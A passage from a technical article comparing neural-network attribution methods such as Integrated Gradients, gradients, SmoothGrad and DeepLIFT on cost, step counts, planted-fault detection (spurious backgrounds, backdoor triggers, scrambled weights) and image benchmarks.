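| 21 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.993 | 1.00 |

With 20 steps, the interval ends are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2. The first nine lie where the slope is 1. The tenth falls on the kink at $x = 1$, where libraries conventionally set the slope to 0, so the score is $2 \times 9/20 = 0.90$. The midpoints are 0.05, 0.15 and so on. Ten of them lie where the slope is 1, so the score is exact. With 21 steps, the eleventh midpoint falls on the kink and the score drops to $2 \times 10/21 = 0.952$, so adding a step makes the midpoint score less accurate.

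Midpoints have a clearer advantage when the slope changes gradually. For $F = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1, one midpoint sample gives exactly 1, while 20 samples at the right ends of the intervals give 1.05. Libraries also use more accurate rules than sampling at one end. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation gives a default of 50 steps with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced and weighted points to integrate polynomials of high degree exactly. Another library, Xplique, also defaults to 50 steps in its *Integrated Gradients* but uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each interval. Much of the advantage can disappear in a ReLU network, because the slope jumps at every crease and a fixed rule chooses its points without regard to where the jumps are.

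The completeness check can also guide the choice of step count. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps until the gap between the total of the scores and the change in output is within 5%. On the example function, sampling at interval ends fails this check with 20 steps and passes with 50. Captum reports the gap along with the scores only if the user asks for it.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, a 2026 paper, proves that this gap equals the numerical error of the integral for all features together, so errors in individual scores can cancel. For example, let $F = f(x_1) - f(x_2)$, where $f$ is the example function, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,2)$. The exact scores are 1 and −1. Twenty samples at interval ends give 0.9 and −0.9, which add up to the correct total of 0, so the gap is 0 even though each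 score is off by 10%. Swain and Singhi (2024) point out in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that the gap is only a lower bound on the total error, so a small gap doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

Swain and Singhi measured the gap between the sum of IG's attributions and the correct total, using the image classifier InceptionV3 and about 40,000 ImageNet photographs. With 16 evenly spaced samples, the gap averaged 71% of the correct total. It fell to 37% with 32 samples, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128, which is still above the 5% target. Anyone who runs 50 evenly spaced steps on such a network without checking the gap could get a rather poor approximation of IG.

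Other networks need far fewer steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses the same kind of integral to score routes through a network instead of pixels. The gap was below 1% at 8 steps, the fewest tested. The ranking of individual routes took more steps to settle. At 64 steps, the top-ranked routes overlapped by more than 90% with those found at 512 steps on the vast majority of 1,012 images. So no step count suits every network, and a ranking may take more steps to settle than the total does.

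### Waiting time and memory

The points on IG's straight line are known before the computation starts, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process many of them at once, as it can with SmoothGrad's noisy copies. Batching shortens the running time but doesn't change the total computation. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, plot IG's running time against its step count and find a bend in the curve. The usual step counts lie beyond the bend, where each extra step adds noticeably to the running time.

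Batching also takes memory, because the GPU must hold every copy's activations until the backward pass has used them. By default, Captum processes all steps for all inputs in one batch, so explaining 10 images with 50 steps means holding 500 copies. According to Captum's documentation, this often exceeds the available memory. The user can either reduce the step count, which may make the scores less accurate, or limit the batch size. A limit of 100 would split the 500 copies into five batches that run one after another.

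Published figures for IG's memory use appear to conflict. Captum's comparison lists it as growing with the number of steps, while *DAVE* (2026) gives IG, SmoothGrad and gradient × input the same order of memory. Captum's figure describes running the steps together, and the figure in *DAVE* is consistent with running them one at a time.

Two measurements on image classifiers suggest that batching makes IG much faster. Myana and colleagues timed IG on ResNet101 with a batch size of 64 on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, and each step took 1.586 milliseconds. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports 1.045 seconds per image for 200 steps on ResNet18 with a batch size of 1, or about 5.2 milliseconds per step. Each step took more than three times as long even though ResNet18 is a much smaller network and ran on a newer, faster GPU, an NVIDIA B200. A batch size of 1 leaves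 most of such a GPU idle, though differences in the software may also have contributed.

For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the average time to explain one film review. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.63 s | 0.81 s |
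| Gradient × input | 0.63 s | 0.80 s |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 s | 1.35 s |
| IG | 6.45 s | 9.05 s |

DeepLIFT took 1.5 and 1.7 times as long as the gradient, close to the 3:2 ratio of work between them. IG took 10 to 11 times as long as the gradient, less than the usual step counts would suggest, perhaps because of batching or a low step count. IG was still fast compared with methods that repeatedly alter the text or the model's activations and rerun the model. For example, Value Zeroing took 45 seconds per review on Llama.

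Running times mean little without the settings used to measure them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of image classifiers, IG took 0.48 seconds per image. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and reruns the network, took 11 seconds, about 500 times as long as SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad therefore took roughly 0.02 seconds, which is about 20 times faster than IG. Given the pass counts, this difference is possible only if SmoothGrad used far fewer samples than IG used steps, or if the software batched the two methods differently. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that SmoothGrad is fast at 50 samples.

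DeepLIFT's low pass count doesn't guarantee a short running time either. *MambaLIFT* (2026) adapts the method to VMamba, an image network with layers that the standard rules don't cover. The adapted version took longer to run than the methods it was compared with on an NVIDIA RTX 5060 with 8 GB of memory. It ran a separate backward pass for each of several baselines, and it computed the multipliers with 64-bit numbers, although the network used 32-bit ones. A better implementation might well be faster, but an engineer with an unusual network has to use the one that exists.

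### Making Integrated Gradients cheaper

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer steps. On the example function, two midpoint samples give the exact answer, but three give 0.67. Placing the samples where the output changes most is more reliable. As a photograph brightens from black along IG's path, the probability of the correct label usually rises early. In one of Bhat and Raychowdhury's examples, it is 0.83 a quarter of the way along and only 0.89 at the end, so evenly spaced steps use three quarters of the computation on the last 0.06.

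Bhat and Raychowdhury cut the path into a few equal intervals, run a forward pass at each boundary, and give each interval a number of steps proportional to the square root of the change in probability across it. If four intervals account for 81%, 9%, 9% and 1% of the change, the square roots are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so 64 steps are split into 36, 12, 12 and 4. Without the square root, the last interval would get less than one step.

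On InceptionV3, with a batch size of 16 on an NVIDIA TITAN Xp, this method reached the same completeness gap 2.6 to 3.6 times faster than evenly spaced steps did. The speedup was largest for the strictest tolerance, and the extra forward passes took at most 3.2% of the running time. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse because some intervals then got very few steps.

The method has the same weakness as the completeness check because both track the total output. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues) gives an example of an image for which the output barely changes over the last 70% of the path while the gradients of individual pixels stay large. Those gradients nearly cancel in the total but still affect the heat map. A scheme that takes few samples in that stretch can therefore pass the check with inaccurate pixel scores.

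Swain and Singhi look at the individual gradients instead. Using 200 images, they estimate where along the path the gradients change fastest, choose sample points that minimise a bound on the error, and reuse those points for every later image. The preparation takes about as much computation as explaining the 200 images. They claim savings of up to fourfold, but for a variant of IG whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image. For ordinary IG, 16 chosen points left a gap of 40%, close to the 37% from 32 evenly spaced ones, so the saving was a little under twofold, and there was none at 128 points.

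In a network made only of piecewise linear operations such as ReLUs, you can also compute the integral exactly. The gradient is constant on each linear piece of the path, so the integral needs only one gradient per piece, weighted by the piece's length. The example function has two pieces and needs two gradients. According to Swain and Singhi, a large image network needs about 14,000 gradients per image, too many for the method to save computation. The method also doesn't work on networks with attention or LayerNorm.

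When a user wants to average IG over many baselines, random sampling can reduce computation further. Ten baselines with 50 steps each require 500 gradients. Gradient SHAP draws a random baseline and a random point on the path for every gradient it computes, so 50 gradients can estimate the average over both baselines and path points, with some sampling noise. In *Extremal Contours* (2025), Gradient SHAP took 0.032 seconds per image on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, compared with 0.099 for IG.

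Adaptive-path methods are often listed beside these methods, but they generally aim for cleaner maps rather than less computation. Guided IG (Kapishnikov et al.) computes the gradient at each step, then moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values. It needs about as many gradients as IG. Each step depends on the previous one, so a GPU can't run the steps for one image in parallel, though it can process several images at once. Swain and Singhi found that its completeness gap was still 61% at 128 steps. SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few features, took 2,040 steps and about 12 seconds per image in the B200 tests.

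Even with these savings, IG needs more than one gradient computation. If 50 evenly spaced steps are enough for a network, a threefold saving still leaves about 17. But a 17-to-1 difference is a much weaker reason to give up completeness than a 300-to-1 difference, so a fair comparison should set the heuristics against a well-sampled IG.

### A million inputs, or one

Suppose a team wants to scan a million photographs for signs that a classifier relies on a watermark. At Myana and colleagues' rate of 1.586 milliseconds per gradient, one gradient per photograph takes 26 minutes on a single A100. Fifty gradients per photograph take 22 hours, and 300 take five and a half days. At the speeds measured on Llama-3.1-8B, a million film reviews would take about a week with the gradient and about 75 days with IG. The running time determines whether the team can repeat the scan after every change to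 the model. The gap can grow further inside language models, where researchers may want to score many thousands of components.

When an engineer is examining one photograph that the classifier got wrong, there is nothing to batch the single gradient with, so the 5.2 milliseconds per step measured on ResNet18 with a batch size of 1 is the better guide. The gradient then takes about 5 milliseconds, and IG with 50 steps takes about a quarter of a second. On the language model, IG takes about 6 seconds and the gradient less than one, but the engineer will spend longer than that reading the review. IG's running time is therefore no reason to use another method here, and the engineer has time to double the steps, check the total again and try a second baseline.

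The team with a million photographs could also run the gradient on all of them, then IG on the thousand that look most suspicious. The second stage adds only about 80 seconds. But the gradient can miss photographs in which the watermark has saturated the output, and IG won't be run on those.

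## Experiments with faults planted on purpose

Sundararajan and colleagues knew of no experiment that could distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty network. Later researchers did this by planting a known fault in the network and checking whether the attribution reveals it. For example, they can train a bird classifier to rely on blue sky, then confirm that it does by showing it empty sky. If an attribution then assigns the sky no importance, it is wrong, whatever axioms the method satisfies. If one backward pass reveals the fault as clearly as IG does, IG's extra gradient computations are unnecessary for finding that fault.

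Most of these experiments compare heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from image processing. It works patch by patch. For two matching patches with mean brightness $a$ and $b$, variances $v$ and $w$, and covariance $c$, the score is

$$\frac{2ab + k}{a^2 + b^2 + k} \cdot \frac{2c + m}{v + w + m}.$$

The left factor compares brightness, and the right factor compares patterns of light and dark. The small constants $k$ and $m$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated noise scores close to 0.

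### A spurious background

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. They cut the animals out of about 10,000 photographs and pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. The researchers used each method to explain the network's predictions on 190 images, then compared the resulting maps with an ideal mask that gives all the credit to the background.

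| Method | Similarity to ideal mask | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.012 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 0.63 | 0.013 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.019 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.70 | 0.019 |

All four methods put clear weight on the background. IG scored 0.08 higher than the plain gradient, well beyond the standard errors, but gradient × input did as well as IG with one backward pass. The gain therefore seems to come from multiplying by the input rather than averaging along the path. SmoothGrad used 50 gradients and scored only 0.01 higher than the plain gradient. Expected Gradients, which averaged IG over 200 training images as baselines, scored 0.63.

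Even the 0.08 may be weak evidence of which map is more accurate. In a patch entirely inside the sky, the ideal mask is uniform, so its variance and its covariance with the attribution are both zero. The right-hand factor of SSIM then becomes $m/(v + m)$, where $v$ is the variance of the attribution, and it is largest when the attribution is uniform too. A smooth, bright map of the sky therefore scores best, even though the network may recognise sky by a few cloud edges. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored only 0.063 and 0.075, probably because squaring leaves most pixels nearly black. But they scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98, when Adebayo and colleagues weighted the ideal mask by each method's map of the bare background. On that comparison, the gradient and SmoothGrad both scored 0.83, and gradient × input and IG both scored 0.85.

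Adebayo and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT on this or any other fault. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule matches gradient × input on ReLU networks without bias terms, so the two might give similar results here, but most networks have bias terms.

In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network on images in which every aeroplane was on a coast and every cat was in a bedroom. The network was 90% accurate on the backgrounds alone and 58% accurate on the objects alone (guessing would give 50%). IG's maps had a similarity of only 0.25 to a mask of the background. The one other method they scored this way, which squares IG's scores and averages them over noisy copies of the image, reached 0.81. With 50 copies and 50 steps per copy, it would need 2,500 gradients.

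Comparing the maps with the mask may be unfair to IG. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, putting cats on coasts and aeroplanes in bedrooms, the network's answer followed the background in 65% of cases and the object in the other 35%, so the network was using both. In the example He and colleagues print, IG highlights both the aeroplane and the sky, while the squared version highlights the sky. The squared map matches the mask better, but it may describe this network less well.

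The two experiments also show that an SSIM score means little outside its own set-up. IG scored 0.70 in one and 0.25 in the other on nearly the same fault, and squaring was associated with a very low score in one and a very high score in the other. The 2020 experiment compared the methods on equal terms, and in it gradient × input revealed the background as well as IG did.

### Signals nobody suspects, and false alarms

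The researchers in these experiments knew where to look, but an engineer who receives a finished model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a network that grades knee arthritis from X-rays but relies, undetected, on a hospital's tag in the image.

They planted three signals: a small text tag, vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In training, each signal appeared with only one label. The tasks were to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal changed its prediction to the linked label on more than 85% of other images, and as sound if no signal did so on more than 10%. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and guided backpropagation, but not DeepLIFT.

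The table covers the case where the engineer suspects the signal and explains images that contain it. It gives the similarity between the maps and an ideal mask that highlights only the signal. Each cell lists the values for hands, knees and dogs, in that order.

| Method | Tag, faulty network | Tag, sound network | Blur, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 | 0.21, 0.13, 0.29 |
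| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 | 0.20, 0.18, 0.30 |
| IG | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 | 0.13, 0.31, 0.35 |

On faulty networks, IG matched the tag better than the gradient did for dogs, about equally well for hands, and slightly worse for knees. The average difference is 0.02, a small improvement for the extra gradients IG requires.

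The middle column is more worrying because these networks ignore the tag, yet their maps highlight it nearly as much. For dogs, the gradient's map matched the tag better on the sound network (0.76) than on the faulty one (0.71), so an engineer who trusted it could reject a good model. The important measure is the gap between the two columns (faulty minus sound). On the hand X-rays, the gap was 0.21 for IG and 0.09 for the gradient, the clearest advantage for IG in these tests. On the knees it was 0.06 for IG and 0.09 for the gradient, and on the dogs it was 0.02 and −0.05. Guided backpropagation gave the most false alarms, but its gaps of 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 were wider on average than IG's.

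An analysis in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* may partly explain the false alarms. The network it analyzes applies a single 3×3 filter, then a ReLU at each position, and sums the results over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. Where the image is uniform, every pixel has the same pattern of active ReLUs and gets the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the filter has learned, and printed letters on an X-ray consist almost entirely of edges.

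An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a tag can skip attribution, paste the tag onto images that lack it, and count how many predictions change. The researchers checked their networks this way.

None of the methods found the blur reliably. The similarity to the ideal mask never exceeded 0.35, and a blur has no clear outline that a person could recognise in a heat map. But a separate table in the paper's appendix gives 0.70 for the gradient and 0.49 for IG, for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays. If the higher figures are right, the gradient did better than IG here.

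To test whether an engineer could notice an unsuspected signal, Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty network's maps with a sound network's on images without the tag. If the maps were very similar, the engineer would have nothing to notice. Similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods. The researchers concluded that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal. By their own rule of thumb, though, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 count as weak similarity, so the gradient and IG maps did change. This may not help an engineer, because noisy gradient maps from two sound networks could differ just as much, and the engineer has no sound network to compare with.

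An attribution method also can't highlight a tag in an image that doesn't contain one. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that contain the suspected signal, and explaining the label linked to it. When nobody has noticed the tag, explaining more images raises the chance of including one that has it. Suppose 1% of images carry the tag and an engineer can run 1,000 gradient computations. That is enough for 50-step IG on 20 images, which have an 18% chance of including at least one tag. It is also enough for the plain gradient on 1,000 images, which will almost certainly include some. Someone still has to look through the maps or sort them automatically, and the plain gradient could fail to highlight the tag if the model's output is saturated.

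### Backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a planted fault with an exact location. The attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training examples and gives those examples a label they choose. The trained network then returns that label for inputs that contain the trigger. He et al. put a white 4×4-pixel square in the bottom right corner of 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their network still classified 95% of clean images correctly, and it gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of images with the square.

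The experiments used triggers because deleting important features can be a misleading test. In one program, deleting the 20% of words that the gradient ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72%, but deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Deletion produces inputs unlike any in the training data, whereas a backdoor's trigger appears there many times.

In one test, the researchers save copies of the network while it learns the backdoor. For each copy, they record the probability of the attacker's label and the share of the trigger that falls within the method's top 10% of pixels. They then correlate the two across the copies. In a second test, they use the finished network and add the trigger gradually, from 10% of it to all of it. In a third, which needs no trigger, they check whether the top features change quickly when the training loss does, and settle when it settles.

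They tested ten methods, including DeepLIFT. Averaged over the three tests, IG scored 0.82 on handwritten digits and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, among the best results on both. The squared, noise-averaged version of IG scored higher, at 0.86 and 0.71. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 200 labels, most methods did well, including the plain gradient.

The partial-trigger test gives some of the best evidence that saturation matters in practice. In one example, the correlation was 0.95 for IG and −0.88 for the gradient. As more of the square appeared, the network became more certain of the attacker's label, while the gradient's top pixels moved away from the square. Saturation would produce this result, because when half the square is enough to decide the label, the remaining pixels barely change the output. IG's path passes through darker versions of the image, where the square may still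 affect the output.

For film reviews, the network was an LSTM and the trigger was a harmless sentence at the end of the review. IG scored 0.82, SmoothGrad 0.75 and DeepLIFT 0.50, all better than the plain gradient. DeepLIFT's weak result fits the earlier finding by Ancona and colleagues that Rescale has no proper rule for the multiplications inside an LSTM. On a detector of malicious PDF files, whose features are all 0 or 1, the plain gradient scored 0.66, one of the two best results, and IG did poorly. On a detector of vulnerable code, IG had the best score, but it was only 0.45.

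A high correlation does not guarantee that anyone would find the trigger. If the share of the square that falls within the top pixels rose linearly with the probability, from 1% to 5%, the correlation would be 1, but the square would be almost invisible in the map. Still, these experiments best justify IG's extra computation when a trigger drives the output to near certainty. The result on PDF files is a reason to run the gradient as well.

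### Wrong labels

In their experiment with wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images of birds and dogs. The resulting network was 88% accurate on new images, compared with 94% for a network trained on correct labels. They then compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained with the wrong label for that image and one from a network trained with the right label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all methods, including IG, so an engineer could not have used the maps to find the mislabeled images, whether the method computed one gradient or many.

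This is not very surprising. The network was 93% accurate on its own training set. If that figure counts the flipped labels as correct, the network may have learned only about a third of them, and the others may have barely affected it. Where the network did memorise a bird as a "dog", it still had to recognise the image, and it could do so from the same outline it would have used to label the image a bird.

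Methods that score training examples are better suited to finding wrong labels, because the errors are in the training set. In a preliminary test on 50 mislabelled images, the researchers ranked training examples by how strongly each one influenced the network's loss on that same example. On average, they had to check 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled image, compared with about half in random order.

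### Scrambled weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the test for damaged weights. The researchers replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random values in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. After each stage, they compared the new maps with the originals. The gradient maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps barely did.

IG and gradient × input gave a mixed result. Their signed scores lost all correlation with the original scores almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the maps still looked similar. In a picture of a bird, the bird remained visible after several stages. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose five pixels of a handwritten digit have the values $(0,0,0,1,1)$. If the last two have gradients of 0.5 and −0.8 in the trained network and −0.6 and 0.4 in the scrambled one, gradient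 × input returns

$$(0,0,0,0.5,-0.8) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,0,0,-0.6,0.4).$$

The signs are opposite, but a map of absolute values highlights the same two pixels both times.

In a related test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shuffles all the training labels and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. The network has learned nothing general about digits, yet its IG and gradient × input maps still show a clear digit, which an analyst could mistake for a sensible explanation. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differ substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels.

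In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the random-weights test on another image classifier, VGG-16. The output of guided backpropagation again barely changed when the upper layers were randomized, and the same was true of several related methods, including one preset combination of LRP rules. They do not list ε-LRP among these methods, which makes sense because it is close to gradient × input on ReLU networks.

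*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) disputes what the test shows, because a useless method can pass it. If a method returns random noise, its maps before and after randomization have zero covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero, which counts as a very good result. Gradients of ReLU networks also look much like noise, so the gradient may do well partly because its maps are noisy and not because they reflect the weights.

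Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should keep some of its features when only the upper layers are randomised. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, no change above them can make the network's output depend on it, so the pixel's score should stay at zero. In an experiment on VGG-16, smooth areas such as a lake and grass were unimportant both before and after the upper layers were randomised. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer, change even less. Randomising a single layer of such a network left its output scores for the 1,000 labels clearly correlated with the originals, so its maps should also stay similar.

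Another objection is that ordinary photographs may contain only one object to highlight, so even an accurate method can seem insensitive to the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that the network used, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network.

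Whether IG passes the original test depends on whether the comparison keeps the sign of the scores. Binder and colleagues cite a reply to that test which found that IG passes with signed scores. The original paper had reported both versions, so the disagreement is mainly about which one matters. If an engineer looks at absolute values, which many heat maps show, the relevant version is the one IG fails.

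Researchers still use the test, including on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image transformer that produces its own maps, and finds that the maps have little similarity to the originals once the weights are random. Given these objections, passing the test is weak evidence that a method is accurate. A map that stays the same when the whole network is random is a much clearer warning, because nothing the network learned remains.

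None of the versions justifies the extra computation IG needs. On Inception v3, the curves for IG and gradient × input coincided, both in SSIM and in the correlation of signed scores. The plain gradient's maps changed more visibly than those of either method. An engineer would rarely need a heat map to find this fault, since resetting a layer usually ruins the model's accuracy, which a few dozen labelled images would reveal.

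### Unfamiliar inputs

The last fault that Adebayo and colleagues planted was a mismatch between the network and its inputs. They made two maps for each small greyscale picture of clothing, one from a network trained on such pictures and one from a network trained on something else. If the two maps look alike, an engineer who sees only the map from the wrong network gets no warning. The table gives the visual similarity (SSIM) of the two maps and the correlation between their pixel rankings.

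| Method | Digit network: similarity | Digit network: rank correlation | Photo network: similarity | Photo network: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.001 | 0.46 | −0.010 |
| Gradient × input | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.64 | −0.003 |
| IG | 0.69 | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The digit network was trained on handwritten digits, and the photo network, VGG-16, on ImageNet. For the gradient, gradient × input and IG, the maps looked moderately similar, but their pixel rankings were unrelated. A shirt was still recognizable in the map even when the network had never seen clothing in this form.

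IG's extra gradients did not make the mismatch easier to see. With the photo network, IG's maps resembled the normal ones more than the plain gradient's did (0.67 against 0.57), so by this measure the mismatch was harder to see with IG. SmoothGrad's maps resembled the normal ones the least of the five methods, but some resemblance remained. The rankings would have exposed the mismatch, but calculating the correlation requires a second network trained on the right kind of data, and an engineer who had that network could use it instead.

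## Benchmarks on ordinary image and text models

Researchers don't know what an ordinary network relies on, as they did in the planted-fault experiments, so they use substitute tests. They remove the highest-scoring features and watch how the output changes, retrain the network on data without those features, or check whether the scores fall on the object that the label names. These tests rank the methods differently, and some rank methods that need one backward pass above IG.

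### Removing features and watching the output

A removal test replaces features with a filler value, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each step. If the highest-scoring features are the ones that matter, the output should fall quickly. Suppose a linear model's output of 9 comes from three features that contribute 5, 3 and 1. Removing them in the correct order, largest first, leaves 4, 1 and then 0, an average of 1.7, while the reverse order leaves 8, 5 and then 0, an average of 4.3. A lower average is better. An insertion test instead reveals the highest-scoring features first and measures how fast the output rises.

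As Myana and colleagues point out, these tests depend only on the order of the scores. In the example, a map with scores of 100, 2 and 1 does as well as one with the correct scores of 5, 3 and 1. Completeness concerns the size of the scores, so satisfying it doesn't improve IG's result on a removal test.

The main objection to removal tests is that they create unnatural inputs. The output may fall because a photograph with grey holes is unlike the images the network was trained on, rather than because the evidence is gone. This concern helped lead Sundararajan and colleagues to an approach based on axioms. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) also cites work by Wang and Wang, who treated the test result as something to optimise. One can search for the removal order that changes the prediction most, but that order may not describe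 how the network handles the intact image.

The filler value also affects the test result. With a black baseline, IG gives a black dog's pixels a score of zero. Replacing those pixels with grey can still change the output, so a test with grey filler penalises IG for missing an effect that it wasn't measuring. Black filler favours IG, because the test then measures the same kind of change that IG divides among the pixels. Cai and colleagues argue that the filler should match the baseline.

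Redundant evidence can also make a correct map look wrong. If either of two watermarks is enough for a label, the label won't change until the test has removed both.

### Checking scores against the object

Localisation tests compare the map with a human-drawn outline of the object, without altering the image. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. A second measure is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the outline. On this measure, a map that gives every pixel the same score gets a result equal to the fraction of the image the object covers, which is fairly high for a large object.

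A third measure, intersection over union, turns the map into a mask by keeping pixels above a threshold. It then divides the area where the mask and the object's outline overlap by the total area they cover. If the object covers 10,000 pixels and the mask marks 500 of them and nothing else, the score is only 0.05, even though the same map could be perfect on the other two measures. Maps that fill the object therefore score higher than maps that pick out a few decisive pixels.

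All three tests measure how well a map agrees with a person's outline of the object, not how faithfully it reflects the network. For example, Adebayo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise birds by the sky. An accurate map of that classifier would put its highest scores outside the bird and fail the pointing game. A method that always highlights the object would be useless to an engineer looking for spurious correlations, however well it scored on these tests.

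### One-pass methods against Integrated Gradients

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares many attribution methods on three standard ImageNet classifiers. The test set has 565 photographs from 50 classes of ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with pixel-by-pixel outlines of the objects. The table gives results for ResNet-50, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the average raw score for the correct label as roughly the first fifth of the pixels are removed, so lower is better.

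| Method | Pointing game | Share on object | Score during removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.556 (0.515–0.596) | 0.481 (0.459–0.504) | 5.91 (5.78–6.04) |
| IG, 100 steps | 0.635 (0.596–0.676) | 0.510 (0.488–0.532) | 5.83 (5.69–5.96) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.727 (0.690–0.765) | 0.543 (0.523–0.564) | 5.29 (5.15–5.43) |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 0.789 (0.756–0.821) | 0.549 (0.530–0.569) | 5.17 (5.02–5.31) |

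DeepLIFT beat IG on all three measures, using one modified backward pass instead of 100 gradients. Their intervals do not overlap on the pointing game or on removal. SmoothGrad ranked first, but its 50 samples take as much compute as 50 steps of IG. IG beat the plain gradient at pointing to the object, but only barely on removal. Increasing IG's steps from 50 to 100 did not improve its removal score, which was 5.82 with 50 steps and 5.83 with 100.

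The order changes on the other two networks, VGG-16 and the image transformer ViT-B/16. Raw scores are on a different scale for each network, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | VGG-16: pointing | VGG-16: removal | ViT-B/16: pointing | ViT-B/16: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.738 | 10.96 | 0.361 | 8.08 |
| IG | 0.770 | 11.89 | 0.513 | 7.93 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 0.701 | 9.32 | not run | not run |
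| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 0.782 | 9.24 | 0.706 | 7.02 |
| AttnLRP | not run | not run | 0.855 | 6.43 |

On VGG-16, DeepLIFT was worse than even the plain gradient at pointing to the object, but it was far better than IG on the removal measure, where IG did worse than the plain gradient. IG used only 20 steps because that setting had done best on a separate set of 50 images. On the transformer, AttnLRP, the version of LRP for transformers, clearly beat IG on both measures. It took 0.10 seconds per image, compared with 1.12 for SmoothGrad.

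The transformer results also held on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, with 2,743 image-label pairs. AttnLRP averaged 2.31 during removal, compared with 3.21 for IG and 3.17 for the plain gradient, so IG's extra gradients did not improve on the plain gradient by that measure. Mehri and colleagues had also found IG no better than gradient × input on ViT-B.

The paper proposes its own method, the Routing Game, and the researchers tried 672 settings of it on the transformer, compared with four for IG and eleven for AttnLRP. The Routing Game scored best on the share of attribution inside the object on all three networks, while versions of LRP did better on pixel removal. The extra tuning is a reason to discount the Routing Game's lead. It matters less when comparing IG with the gradient, DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad, since the researchers invented none of these methods.

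Some of the differences come from the scoring rules. For most methods, the pointing game depends on a single pixel, but KernelSHAP, a sampling method that scores whole patches of an image, gives its top score to about a thousand pixels. The standard rule counts a hit if any of them touches the object. KernelSHAP scored 0.965 on ResNet-50 under this rule, but 0.825 when one of its top pixels was picked at random. Averaging every map over squares of 16 by 16 pixels raised SmoothGrad to 0.919, DeepLIFT to 0.793, IG to 0.743 and the gradient to 0.630. The order stayed the same, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few stray pixels.

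### Retraining after removal

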